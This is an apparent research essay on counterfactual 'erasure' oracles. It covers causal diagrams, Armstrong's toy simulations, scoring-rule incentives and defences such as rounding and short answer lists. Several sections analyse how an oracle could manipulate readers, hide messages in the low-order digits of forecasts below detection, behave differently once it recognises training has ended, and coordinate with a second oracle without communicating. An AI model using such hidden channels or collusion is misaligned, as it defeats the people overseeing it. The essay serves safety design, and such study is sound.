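A *causal influence diagram* shows the variables in a decision as nodes, with an arrow from one to another if the first affects the second. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses these diagrams to work out which variables an agent would gain by controlling. Roughly, an agent may gain from influencing a variable if a path of arrows leads from that variable to the agent's reward. For an ordinary oracle, arrows lead from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, so the oracle can affect the world through its answer and may increase its reward by doing so.

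The paper then presents Armstrong's design as the toss of a biased coin. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero. This cuts the arrows into the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to affect the world, though it still can. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine sets the reward to 1 if the answer was correct and −1 if it was not. This cuts the arrow from the answer to the world, so the oracle can't act on its incentive to affect the world.

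Both diagrams take the result of the toss as given, so neither can show whether the oracle has a reason to interfere with the coin. It would have a reason if it received 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An oracle that is right with probability r would then expect 2r − 1 points on tails, which is positive for questions it usually gets right and negative for those it usually gets wrong.

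*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses a twin network, which is a single diagram containing two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy but not in the counterfactual one, and only the counterfactual copy has an arrow to the reward. Because no path leads from the actual world to the reward, it is easy to see why the oracle gains nothing from a self-fulfilling prophecy.

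The twin diagram describes what the oracle should maximize, but nobody can observe the counterfactual copy to calculate the score. Everitt and colleagues refer readers to the coin toss for a practical procedure. When an answer is actually erased, we can observe what happens if nobody reads it. If E is independent of everything else that affects F, the erased episodes are a fair sample of what would have happened in the other episodes had their answers gone unread.

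### Erasure inside the oracle's model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the erasure into the oracle's own calculations. It separates a *learning world*, in which the oracle observes what really happens, from a *planning world*, a model in which it compares possible answers. From its observations, the oracle learns to predict how the world responds to whatever appears on its screen. In the planning world, people always see a blank screen, whatever answer the oracle is considering. The oracle finds the answer that would best predict the outcome there and displays it on the real screen.

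In the running example, an accurate learned model would predict a probability of 0.4 after a blank screen and 0.6 after a screen showing 0.6. The planning world uses only the first prediction, so the oracle displays 0.4. The planning world is inaccurate by design about what people will see, but the learned model it relies on can still accurately predict how they would react.

This version avoids some of the problems with P(E). In the world the Oracle plans for, every answer is erased before anyone reads it, so no answer can change the probability of erasure, and the sign of the score no longer matters. A small P(E) also doesn't shrink the difference in expected score between a good answer and a bad one.

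The difficulty is now in the learning, because if the real screen always shows an answer, the system never observes how people behave when it is blank. Holtman interprets Armstrong's real erasures as exploration, the occasional random actions that a learning system takes to find out what they lead to. Holtman also suggests that a system could learn without hiding anything, by using earlier occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions. Those answers told people as little about the present question as a blank screen would. But an answer to another question may still change what people do, and if the screen has never been blank, nobody can check the prediction of 0.4 against a case when it was blank.

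## Two simulations of erasure

Armstrong published two simulations of a counterfactual oracle, one in his paper on oracles and the other in 2019. Both are demonstrations on very small programs, and a reader can check most of the results by hand.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies, named A to Z. The network's input is a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 for the company in question and a 0 for every other company. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and outputs a single number, the forecast. Expected profits fall by 1 from each company to the next, from 25 for company A to 0 for company Z. Actual profits vary randomly around these figures with a standard deviation of 1.

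These are the profits when nobody reads the forecast. Let u be a company's unread profit and p the forecast. If people do read the forecast, the company makes

0.7u + 0.6p,

so a high forecast partly brings about a high profit. For example, suppose a company would have made 6 and the oracle correctly forecasts 6. Once people have read that forecast, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

The program adjusts the network only after erased episodes, when it compares the forecast with the unread profit. Armstrong plotted the squared error for both kinds of episode against the number of erased episodes. The error in erased episodes fell until only the random variation in profits remained. The error in published episodes also fell at first but then levelled off.

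This happens because the two errors vanish at different forecasts. In an erased episode the error is p − u, which is zero when p = u. In a published episode it is

p − (0.7u + 0.6p) = 0.4p − 0.7u,

which is −0.3u when p = u. The table shows both errors, ignoring their signs, for a company with an unread profit of 6.

| Forecast | Error if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it | Error if people read it |
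|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 10.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The height of the plateau follows from the −0.3u, which gives 0.09u² when squared. The average of u² over the 26 expected profits is 212.5, so the published error levels off at about 0.09 × 212.5, or 19. Random variation adds another half a point. Most of the error comes from the most profitable companies. Company A makes 32.5 after a forecast of 25, while the forecast for company Z is right either way. More training would not lower the plateau, because the network already gives the answer that its training rewards.

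Armstrong also noticed that the error starts out lower in published episodes than in erased ones. An untrained network that outputs numbers near zero has a squared error of about 212 when nobody reads its forecasts, but only 0.49 × 212.5, or about 104, when people do, because its low forecasts lower profits and bring them closer to the forecasts. Forecasts are more accurate in published episodes until they reach half the profit that would occur if nobody read them. Someone who checked the network early in training could therefore conclude that publication made it more accurate.

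The first version of the paper included the remark that, unless the profit is 0, the oracle can never predict it correctly once people know the prediction, because 70% and 60% do not add up to 100%. We can test this by looking for a self-consistent forecast:

p = 0.7u + 0.6p, so p = 1.75u.

For the company with an unread profit of 6, this is 10.5. If the oracle announces 10.5, the company makes 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so the forecast is right. The remark is therefore false for published forecasts in general, though it is true for an oracle that always reports the unread profit. If the percentages added up to 100, the unread profit would be self-consistent, and the same number would be right in both kinds of episode. Armstrong's later version omits the remark.

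A network trained on published episodes instead would have moved towards forecasting 1.75u, where the error on published episodes is zero. So the training episodes determine which of two accurate forecasters Alice gets. The network trained on erased episodes understates published profits, but it ranks the companies correctly, because publishing its forecasts multiplies every expected profit by 1.3. Alice could also correct the forecasts by multiplying them by 1.3 if she knew the rule, but with real companies she would have to estimate how people react.

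The experiment does not test whether erasure prevents manipulation, because each company has only one self-consistent forecast and no answer earns a high score by tricking anyone. Armstrong's 2019 simulation added an answer that earns a high score through manipulation.

### A number with a cheating answer

In each turn of this simulation an oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and then an outcome y occurs. The oracle's loss is (x − y)², so lower is better. The outcome is random, and both its mean f(x) and its standard deviation g(x) depend on the announcement:

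| Number announced | Mean outcome f(x) | Standard deviation g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to −2.5 | 2x + 2 | 0 |
| −2.5 to −1 | 2x + 2 | 1 |
| −1 to 1 | x + 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 5 | −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 | x |

The expected loss is (x − f(x))² + g(x)², the squared error in the mean plus the variance. Two announcements are self-consistent, −2 and 4. At −2 the standard deviation is 1, so the expected loss is 1. At 4 the standard deviation is 4, so the expected loss is 16, even though the oracle has the mean right. The expected loss is lowest at −2.5, where the outcome is always −3, so the oracle is always wrong by 0.5 and its loss is 0.25.

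Armstrong made one exception to these rules by giving the oracle a perfect score for any answer in a tiny region around 2.5. The exception represents an answer that succeeds by hacking the scoring system or tricking a person. Without it, announcing 2.5 would have an expected loss of about 8.9.

He compared four oracles over runs of 10,000 turns, repeating the experiment 1,000 times.

The oracle that *ignores its own influence* starts with a random number and then announces the average of all the outcomes it has seen. It ended at 4 in 69.3% of runs and at −5 in the other 30.7%. The self-consistent point at −2 separates the two results. Between −2 and 4, outcomes are on average higher than the announcement, so the running average climbs. Below −2, outcomes are on average lower, so the announcement falls until it reaches the limit at −5, where the mean outcome is −8 and the loss is 9. If the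 starting numbers are spread evenly, 30% of them are below −2, which is close to the 30.7% Armstrong observed.

Learning increased this oracle's loss. Announcing 0 has an expected loss of 2, but a run that starts there usually ends at 4 with a loss of 16. The oracle keeps correcting its estimate of the mean without accounting for how each correction moves the outcome and increases the variance. Armstrong added that a steeper curve around 4 would have led to chaotic behaviour. That would be true of an oracle that repeated the latest outcome, but an oracle that averages takes smaller and smaller steps, so it should still settle.

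The *low-bandwidth oracle* can announce only the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It tries them in rotation for 1,000 turns, then sticks with whichever had the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in 49.7%. Both have an expected loss of 1. After −2, the mean outcome is also −2, and the loss comes from random variation. After −3, the outcome is always −4, so the forecast is always wrong by 1 even though the world is perfectly predictable. The two forecasts get the same accuracy score. This is a small example of the incentive to make the world more predictable.

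The oracle never finds the cheating answer, 2.5, because it chooses only among whole numbers. If Armstrong had set the cheating answer at 2, the same oracle would have found it. A short list is safe only if every answer on it is harmless, which is more likely when cheating answers are rare.

The *high-bandwidth oracle* searches in the same way but chooses from 101 numbers, spaced a tenth apart. These include −2.5, which has the lowest honest loss, and 2.5, the cheating answer. Once it finds the cheating answer, it announces nothing else for the rest of the run. It needs no insight into the scoring system or into people, because it tries every number. In practice, trying the dangerous answer even once might do the harm.

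The *counterfactual oracle* has a 1 in 10 chance of erasure in each turn. An erasure replaces its announcement with 0, and the outcome depends on that 0 instead of the oracle's own answer. The program marks the erased turns, and the oracle averages the outcomes of those turns only. After an announcement of 0, outcomes have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the oracle's answer approaches 1. By the end of a run, the oracle has averaged about 1,000 erased outcomes, and its answer is typically within about 0.03 of 1.

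Armstrong gives this oracle's loss as (x − 1)², which falls to zero. That leaves out the variance of the outcome. The expected squared error in an erased turn is

(x − 1)² + 1,

so even the best answer has a loss of 1. The missing constant doesn't change which answer is best, but it matters when comparing the oracles, because the losses of the other three include the variance. The next table includes it throughout. For the counterfactual oracle it shows the error in the turns when people read the answer, which is higher than in the turns that count towards its loss.

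| Oracle | Where it settles | Expected squared error when people read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 4 (69.3% of runs) or −5 (30.7%) | 16 or 9 |
| 11 allowed answers | −2 (50.3%) or −3 (49.7%) | 1 |
| 101 allowed answers | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 |

The oracle that cheats has the best score, so the last column is a poor basis for choosing an oracle. The counterfactual oracle has an error of 2 because people who read its forecast of 1 bring about a mean outcome of 2. Its forecast describes what would have happened after an announcement of 0, and so depends on that default. If erasures had replaced the announcement with −1, the oracle would have settled at 0.

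The comparison between the last two oracles isn't quite fair, because Armstrong changed two things at once. The high-bandwidth oracle searches for the answer with the lowest loss, while the counterfactual one only takes an average. An averaging program might miss the cheat because it doesn't search. But we can work out what a searching oracle would do if only erased turns counted. Announcing 2.5 would have an expected loss of 1.5² + 1 = 3.25, because an erasure replaces the 2.5 before it has any effect. Announcing 1 would have an expected loss of 1, so the oracle would choose 1.

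Erasure would also make this search safer. An erased announcement has no effect on the outcome, so a single erased outcome shows what all 101 answers would have scored. The oracle would not have to announce 2.5 to anyone to learn that it earns nothing. The high-bandwidth oracle can't learn this way, because each announcement changes the outcome and it can only find out how by making the announcement.

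### What a small learner cannot show

In both simulations the learner converges on the expected outcome given erasure, as the proof in the previous section predicts. This is a useful check on the algebra, but a failure would have been surprising, because Armstrong wrote the main premise, that an erased answer cannot affect the outcome, into the code. It is harder to know whether a more complicated learner would still pursue only the reward that the formula gives it.

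*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a reason for doubt, also from toy experiments. In one of them, a program repeatedly predicts two random quantities with mean zero and is scored by squared error. Predicting zero for both is best for the current step. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one quantity, the other has no variance in the next step. So a prediction slightly above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes the next step easier. Ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this, because it adjusts each prediction to fit the current data.

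The researchers then added population-based training, a method that trains many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss function stayed the same, but large populations often learned to make the bad prediction, because copies that had made the world easier to predict had better records when the method chose which to keep. In a second test, without this training method, a common learning algorithm set to value only its immediate reward still gave up immediate reward for later reward in three runs out of five.

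These results are relevant to Armstrong's assumption that the oracle is episodic. In his 2019 simulation, an oracle cannot make later turns easier, because each outcome depends only on the current announcement. Real forecasts would have lasting effects. If people read nine answers out of ten, those nine could change the circumstances in which the tenth is erased and scored. Training that kept the oracles with the best long-run scores might then favour published answers that made later questions easier, even though no published answer is rewarded. Whether that happens depends on both the training method and the reward.

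Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that could change its readers' interests. Population-based training caused extra shifts in those interests only when the learners were more than 60% accurate. A weak learner may therefore pass a test that a stronger one would fail, so a network with 128 hidden neurons is a poor stand-in for a powerful oracle.

Armstrong's learners also have no model of their own training. A capable system might know that its developers score it only under erasure, and it might behave well during training to act differently later. There is some evidence that present systems can recognise training. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight language models were shown two sentences and had their internal activity disturbed while they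 processed one of them. All eight could identify the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time once the disturbance was strong enough. One disturbance was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Developers normally use dropout only in training, so a model that notices it has a clue that it is being trained.

Recognising dropout falls far short of working out a reward scheme. But Fornasiere and colleagues also cite a June 2026 report in which Anthropic wrote that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". Even if the erasure is drawn only after the oracle has answered, the oracle could still notice that training has ended and that no further answers will count. Neither of Armstrong's programs could respond to such a clue, so we can't learn from them what a system that could respond would do.

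### Work since 2019

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains or scores a modern language model under erasure. Later work has mostly been on design and theory, such as Holtman's version, in which erasures happen only inside the oracle's model of the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on fixed data, so that the consequences of publishing its answers never influence its training. The formal argument for this proposal relies on assumptions about how training behaves.

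Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that once we have read an answer, a forecast that assumes we never read it describes a situation we are not in. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a range fixed by a mathematical rule, so that the oracle has no choice about what to report. Under a mild assumption about how readers react to ranges, the range runs from the outcome without any forecast to the self-consistent forecast reached by repeated updating. For Armstrong's company, which makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a forecast, the range would be 6 to 10.5. The counterfactual forecast of 6 is the bottom of this range, and the profit of 7.8 that the company makes after people read that forecast is within it.

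The closest practical analogue to erasure comes from medicine. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies scores that estimate a patient's risk of illness. Its main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, and fewer of these women then become ill, so a score updated on their data would underestimate the risk for similar women in future. The paper proposes choosing some patients at random, calculating no score for them, and treating them according to the best practice without one. Statisticians then fit the next score to data from these patients alone.

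The random group serves the same purpose as Armstrong's erased episodes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also give a practical reason to want the counterfactual number. They imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors adjust treatment to the score, a self-consistent score might be 30%. That score would be accurate but would prompt milder treatment than the patient's untreated risk warrants. The paper supports Armstrong's way of collecting data but has little bearing on incentives, because a fitted statistical formula does not choose its answers for their effects.

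The patients in the random group also go without a useful score, so their care may be worse. A larger group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without a score, and much of the paper is about finding the best size. With a suitable group size, and under simplifying assumptions, the total loss for a population of N people grows only in proportion to N^(2/3), so the average loss per person falls as the population grows.

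## The low-order digits of an answer

Suppose an oracle expects an event with probability 0.4 but reports 0.4000731952806. The regret under squared error is the square of the difference, about five billionths of a point. Squared error therefore holds the leading digits of an answer firmly in place and leaves the trailing ones almost free. Erasure loosens them further, because the scorer marks only a fraction P(E) of the answers. A shift of δ lowers the expected reward by

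P(E) · δ².

The table shows how much the oracle loses by changing the digit in one decimal place by 1, if it starts from its true expectation and 1 episode in 100 is erased.

| Decimal place changed | Shift δ | Loss in an erased episode | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Second | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Third | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Sixth | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁴ |

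The expected loss from changing a digit falls by a factor of 100 with each further decimal place, but every digit holds about 3.3 bits of information. If the oracle reports the first three decimals honestly and sets the next ten however it likes, the answer moves by less than 0.001, so the expected loss is below 10⁻⁶ × P(E). The ten free digits hold about 33 bits, enough to pick out one item from a list of ten billion.

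The low-order digits of a thousand such answers can together hold about 33,000 bits, or four thousand characters of plain text. The total loss is still less than a tenth of what the oracle would lose by changing the first decimal digit of a single answer by 1.

In 2017, Armstrong considered an oracle that gives most weight to its reward for the present question and very little to later rewards. As a remedy, he advised Alice to allow fewer significant figures, so that the oracle would lose too much reward by giving a wrong answer. He gave no figures for how much freedom the digits leave, but the figures follow directly from the scoring rule.

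### Any other motive can outweigh the score

An oracle that maximizes only its present reward reports honest digits, because dishonest ones never earn it anything. Erasure removes the incentive to misuse the digits but does not penalize misuse.

This matters if training has left the oracle with some other motive, however slight. Let V be the expected value to the oracle of sending a particular altered answer, measured in points of score. The oracle will alter its answer whenever

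V > P(E) · δ².

When P(E) is 1 in 100, a motive worth more than 10⁻⁸ points is enough to shift the answer by 0.001. A motive worth a little over 10⁻⁶ points is enough to shift it by 0.01, which Alice could see in the second decimal place.

Rarer erasures make the problem worse. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, a post announcing Armstrong's paper, a reader asked why the oracle could not assume that people would ignore all its future answers too, so that Alice could safely repeat a question. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be predicting a world with many erasures in a row and a very frustrated Alice. He would rather lower the probability of erasure than let her ask again. Lowering it is harmless if the oracle has no other motive, but if it has one, making erasures ten times rarer cuts the expected penalty for every shift to a tenth.

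Economists have studied the same conflict in human forecasters. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider a city that asks experts for the chance of a flood and then decides how much to spend on barriers. The city pays the experts according to a proper scoring rule, but an expert with ties to a construction company also gains from each extra dollar spent on barriers.

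A simple case with one expert shows why the score cannot win outright. Let q be the expert's true probability and r the report. The city spends ℓ dollars for each unit of r, the expert gains C for each dollar spent, and the scorer charges B(r − q)² for inaccuracy. The expert chooses r to maximize

Cℓr − B(r − q)²,

so the best report is too high by Cℓ/(2B). The gain from a small exaggeration is proportional to its size, while the loss is proportional to its square, so some exaggeration always pays. For an oracle under erasure, B is P(E). The city ends up overspending by Cℓ²/(2B). The slope ℓ counts twice because a steeper response gives the expert more to gain from each unit of exaggeration and also makes each unit change the spending more.

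Wüthrich and colleagues prove a much more general result. If the decision depends on the reports at all and the forecasters care about the decision, no finite budget guarantees the decision that honest reports would have produced. For small outside interests, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the size of those interests divided by the budget. With n forecasters and a city that responds to their average, it is roughly

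(γ/β) · ℓ²/n,

where γ is the forecasters' total outside interest and β is the city's budget. Consulting more people therefore helps, provided that the total outside interest stays the same. Copies of one oracle would not meet this condition. If each copy has the same leftover motive, γ grows in proportion to n and cancels the benefit.

The result is more hopeful when the outside interest is a bribe, because a briber who cannot profit won't try. A large enough budget for paying forecasters can therefore make every report honest. In one example, a city plans to spend between $30 million and $130 million, and the construction company keeps 5 per cent as profit. Payments of $100 million would guarantee honesty from a single forecaster, and $1 million in total would be enough with a hundred. An oracle's leftover motive is its own, so there is no briber to deter and the impossibility result applies.

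### Larger rewards and more curved rules

Alice could multiply every score by a constant K, which raises the threshold to K · P(E) · δ². If erasures happen 1 time in 100, setting K to 100 compensates for their rarity. But protecting each further decimal place to the same standard requires multiplying K by another 100, so ten further places require multiplying it by 10²⁰.

Whether rescaling works depends on the oracle's motive. If the oracle wants to save computation, a larger score can outweigh the saving. But in Armstrong's worst case, release would bring the oracle the highest possible reward. If Alice scales up that reward along with the others, V grows by the same factor, so rescaling doesn't help her.

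She could instead choose a more curved g. For small shifts, the regret of any smooth rule is approximately

½ g″(μ) · δ²,

where μ is the true expectation. Squared error has g″ = 2 everywhere. The logarithmic rule has g″ = 1/(μ(1 − μ)), so a small shift costs about 2.1 times as much as under squared error when μ is 0.4, and about 50 times as much when μ is 0.01. This is less protection than it sounds, because the loss still falls with the square of the shift. At 0.4, a given motive can move the answer about 0.7 times as far as before, which takes away only half a bit of freedom.

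The logarithmic rule manages this partly because its penalties have no upper limit. If scores for a yes-or-no question have to lie between 0 and 1, the average of g″ over all probabilities cannot exceed 2. We can see this by adding up the most that a report can change the score if the event happens and the most it can change the score if it does not:

[S(1, 1) − S(1, 0)] + [S(0, 0) − S(0, 1)] = g′(1) − g′(0).

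Each bracket is at most 1, and the right-hand side is the average of g″ over the range from 0 to 1. Squared error reaches the limit everywhere, so a bounded rule can be stricter than squared error in one place only by being laxer in another. *Eliciting Information from participants with Competing Incentives and Dependent Beliefs*, an early version of the work on competing incentives, likewise describes the quadratic rule as the best in the worst case.

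Alice can still do better if she knows where precision matters. Wüthrich and colleagues propose a payment rule that spreads half of the curvature evenly and puts the other half where the decision is most sensitive to the report. Suppose a single forecast affects a decision only between 0.45 and 0.55. Within that range, their rule penalizes small shifts 5.5 times as heavily as an even rule with the same total curvature. Outside that range, it penalizes them half as heavily as the even rule does, but shifts there do not affect the decision.

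Curvature also determines how hard a forecaster works. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) models an expert who pays for each flip of a biased coin before reporting the bias x. When flips are cheap, the expert's expected squared error is proportional to

√(x(1 − x)/g″(x)).

Scoring the oracle only under erasure multiplies g″ by P(E), so erasures 1 time in 100 make the expected squared error ten times as large. If the coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time and each flip deducts a millionth of a point, an expert scored every time by squared error flips it about 490 times and is typically off by 0.02. One scored 1 time in 100 flips it 49 times and is typically off by 0.07. If computation carries any penalty for the oracle, even the second decimal may be mostly noise. A rule that suits the question can help, and *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that standard rules such as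 the quadratic one can be very far from optimal.

Experiments with people suggest that a proper rule does not guarantee honest answers either. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a widely respected rule that rewards people with chances of winning a prize. They found that telling people about the incentives made their reports less truthful. In *Costly Beliefs in Elicitation*, Alistair Wilson (2024) argues that steep incentives are essential when an accurate answer takes effort. An oracle that maximizes its score exactly would not make the mistakes people make, but a trained system may not maximize exactly.

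### Why checking outcomes does not help

Alice might hope to catch altered digits by comparing forecasts with what happened. Suppose the oracle reports 0.401 on a long series of questions whose true probability is 0.4. The share of events that happen varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.24/N)

over N independent questions. For a bias of 0.001 to stand out by two standard errors, N has to be 960,000. For a bias of 0.0001 it has to be 96 million.

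Alice can use only erased forecasts for this test, because people's reactions to a published forecast may move its outcome by far more than 0.001. At 1 erasure in 100, a million erased forecasts would take a hundred million episodes with one question each. She could ask many questions per episode, but each would add less evidence if their outcomes depend on one another.

Even this assumes that the bias always points the same way. Digits that carry a message would push some forecasts up and others down, so the average would look right. Alice could look for a worse average score instead, but the expected penalty is so flat near its minimum that shifts of up to 0.001 add less than a millionth to a penalty of 0.24. The oracle therefore loses almost nothing by altering these digits, and Alice would need tens of billions of questions to detect the change from the scores alone.

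### Rounding and noise

Removing the low-order digits is easier than policing them. If Alice allows only two decimal places, a probability can take 101 values, from 0.00 to 1.00.

| Decimals allowed | Possible answers | Bits | Largest regret from rounding | Regret for moving one step from an exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3.5 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 101 | 6.7 | 0.000025 | 0.0001 |
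| 3 | 1,001 | 10.0 | 0.00000025 | 0.000001 |

Two decimals look like a good compromise for most questions. Rounding moves the forecast by at most 0.005, so the regret is at most 0.000025. Rare disasters are an exception, because 0.001 and 0.004 both round to 0.00, and the difference may matter a great deal to a reader. Alice could give such questions a finer scale near zero. She also has to limit the number of questions, since a thousand two-decimal answers can still carry about 6,700 bits.

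The last column gives the expected penalty that a false answer adds when the true expectation is one of the allowed values. Between those values, the added penalty is lower. If the oracle's expectation is 0.404, answering 0.41 instead of 0.40 adds only 0.00002 to its expected penalty, and at the midpoint, 0.405, the two answers have equal expected penalties. In general, the added penalty is 0.02d, where d is the distance from the expectation to the midpoint. A very weak motive can therefore still determine which of two neighbouring answers the oracle gives on some questions. Similarly, the theorem on competing incentives implies that if a decision jumps by some amount as the reports change, the slightest outside interest can distort it by at least a sixteenth of the jump in the worst case, whatever the budget.

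A simple program outside the oracle should round the answer to two decimals before anyone reads it, because Alice should not rely on the oracle to do so. The scorer should then score the rounded number. If it scores the original instead, an oracle that expects 0.404 can report just over 0.405, which Alice sees as 0.41, and lower its expected score by only about 0.000001. If the rounded number is scored, getting Alice to see 0.41 lowers the oracle's expected score by twenty times as much.

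Suppose the oracle values raising the published figure by one step at 10⁻⁸ points, erasures happen 1 time in 100, and true expectations are spread evenly between the allowed values. The oracle will then push about 1 answer in 10 up a step if the scorer marks the original number, but only about 1 in 200 if the scorer marks the rounded number.

Instead of rounding, a device outside the oracle could add a random amount between −0.005 and 0.005 to each answer after the oracle has committed to it. Like rounding to two decimals, this leaves room for 6.7 bits and adds an average squared error of about 0.000008. An oracle with a weak motive no longer has ties to exploit, though it can still gain from small exaggerations. If the program adds the noise and then rounds, while the scorer marks the original number, the motive in the last example again changes about 1 answer in 200. But anyone who collects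 many noisy copies of the same answer can average the noise away, so Alice must draw the noise only once per question. Rounding seems better, since it works as well and anyone can check it by looking at the answer.

### A short list of answers

The low-bandwidth oracle takes this approach furthest. The oracle chooses an answer from Alice's short list, and she reads it and rewards the oracle according to what then happens. Without erasure, the oracle may well have a reason to manipulate her, so her only protection is that the list is short.

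In Armstrong's example, the oracle has to pick the company on a list whose shares will do best over the year. If its choice comes r-th out of L, Alice can give a reward of (L − r)/(L − 1), which falls evenly from 1 for first place to 0 for last. If she mainly wants the winner, she can give 1/r instead. With 26 companies, second place gets 0.96 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second. When one company is clearly ahead, the oracle also loses more reward for a deliberate wrong answer under the second.

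She doesn't have to define success in advance, because a capable oracle can predict how she will judge the result. She can therefore ask questions that no automatic scorer could mark. To choose among research projects, for example, she could fund the project the oracle names and another picked at random, and reward the oracle if she prefers the project it named.

Nobody knows how short the list must be, because nobody knows the smallest message that would be dangerous. Armstrong suggests that it could be tiny if the box has a flaw that the output can exploit, or huge if the oracle has to persuade many sceptical people who each hold a veto. The content of the list also matters, since his simulated oracle with 101 allowed answers found the one that cheated. A commenter on *Contest* described a danger in lists of actions. If one of the actions would stop a hostile AI that is about to appear,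 and that AI would reward the oracle, the oracle has a reason to recommend a different action, even if the list has only two.

An answer can also help bring about the result, because people read it. Armstrong tested this by training a network to name the most profitable of 14 companies picked at random from his 26 imaginary ones. In one version, being named added 10 to the profit of an even-numbered company and took 10 from that of an odd-numbered one. The network had to favour even-numbered companies, including when an odd-numbered one would have earned slightly more without an announcement. It named the most profitable company less often than in the version without reactions, because the task was harder.

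He concludes that the best questions are those where the answer that would be right if nobody heard it stays right after it is announced, and the worst are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely. He adds that if the oracle cares slightly about later episodes, Alice should shorten the list further and avoid questions with several close candidates for the top answer. The oracle would lose as little expected score by exploiting a near-tie on the list as by exploiting one between 0.40 and 0.41.

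### When two restricted oracles combine their answers

Armstrong shows that asking several restricted oracles for one piece each of a long answer can fail. In his example, Alice faces a hundred doors, with a prize behind one and traps behind the rest. The dangerous message is six bits long, so she won't let any oracle choose among a hundred answers. She asks one oracle for the first digit of the winning door's number and another for the second. Each oracle has only ten possible answers, a little over three bits, so neither can send the message alone.

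But Alice can't open a door until she has both digits, so neither oracle has received its reward when the second one answers. Together, their answers have room for six bits. If the first oracle supplies half the message, the second gains by supplying the other half, since both then get the highest reward. The first can predict this, so the two can cooperate without communicating.

Armstrong's solution is to end one oracle's episode before asking the next. Suppose the building has ten doors, each leading to ten more, and a sign behind the correct first door confirms the choice. Alice asks the first oracle for a door, goes through it, rewards the oracle and ends the episode. She asks the second oracle about the next set of doors only after that. The first oracle cannot complete the message while it can still be rewarded, so it has no reason to begin. The second oracle cannot send all six bits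 by itself.

Few forecasts can be split up this easily. Alice could ask one low-bandwidth oracle for the first decimal of a probability and another for the second, but she would need the outcome of the same event to score both digits. She couldn't reward the first oracle until she knew the outcome, and by then she would no longer need the second oracle's answer.

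## What it means to condition on erasure

Even when a counterfactual oracle answers honestly, it predicts what would happen if its answer were erased and nobody read it, so the prediction can be wrong for people who do read it. In the running example, the oracle reports E(F|E), which is 0.4, but the event has probability 0.5 once people have read that answer.

### When the gap matters

Let μ be E(F|E). After publication, the truth differs from the forecast by f(μ) − μ, which is exactly the effect of publishing it. This difference is zero if readers cannot influence F, as with an earthquake or the revenue of a quarter that has already closed. The difference is also harmless if Alice only needs a comparison that publication preserves, such as which of Armstrong's imaginary companies will earn the most.

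The gap does harm when someone plans around the forecast. Suppose a supplier should stock up if the event has a chance of at least 0.45. The supplier reads 0.4 and buys nothing, although the chance is now 0.5. Alice could notice from past records that events forecast at 0.4 happen half the time, and announce 0.5 instead. But people would then react to the new figure, and the chance would rise to 0.55. Repeated public corrections lead to 0.6, the self-consistent forecast. A private correction works better, because a supplier who reads 0.4 as 0.5 without announcing it hardly changes the outcome.

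Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. A forecast that ignores these effects is a poor guide to what will happen to the company.

For a warning, though, we should ask about the world in which nobody reads the forecast. When the counterfactual oracle gives the dam a 0.9 chance of failure and the engineers reinforce it, the forecast is badly wrong about what happens next, but it may have saved the dam. Holtman makes the same point about questions that ask an oracle to identify risks, where we want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. The engineers need to know how likely the dam is to fail if they carry on as they are, and the 0.9 is an estimate of that.

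Wei Dai, who submitted many of the entries in *Contest*, noticed a problem with such warnings. If a disaster destroys the scorer, the oracle never receives a score for having predicted it. Suppose an attack that would do this has a 0.1 chance of happening. The scorer can mark the forecast only if the attack doesn't happen, so the oracle does best by reporting 0.

Another commenter suggested scoring the oracle immediately as if the attack had happened, then correcting the score later if the scorer is still running. The expected score becomes

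0.1 · S(1, o) + 0.9 · S(0, o),

and the best report is 0.1, as it should be. The reply was that this might work for an oracle that directly maximizes its score, but not for one that learns from past episodes, because only oracles that survived would have any episodes to learn from. Fortunately, few attacks are certain to succeed. The oracle could still predict a failed attack, and Alice could treat that prediction as an alarm.

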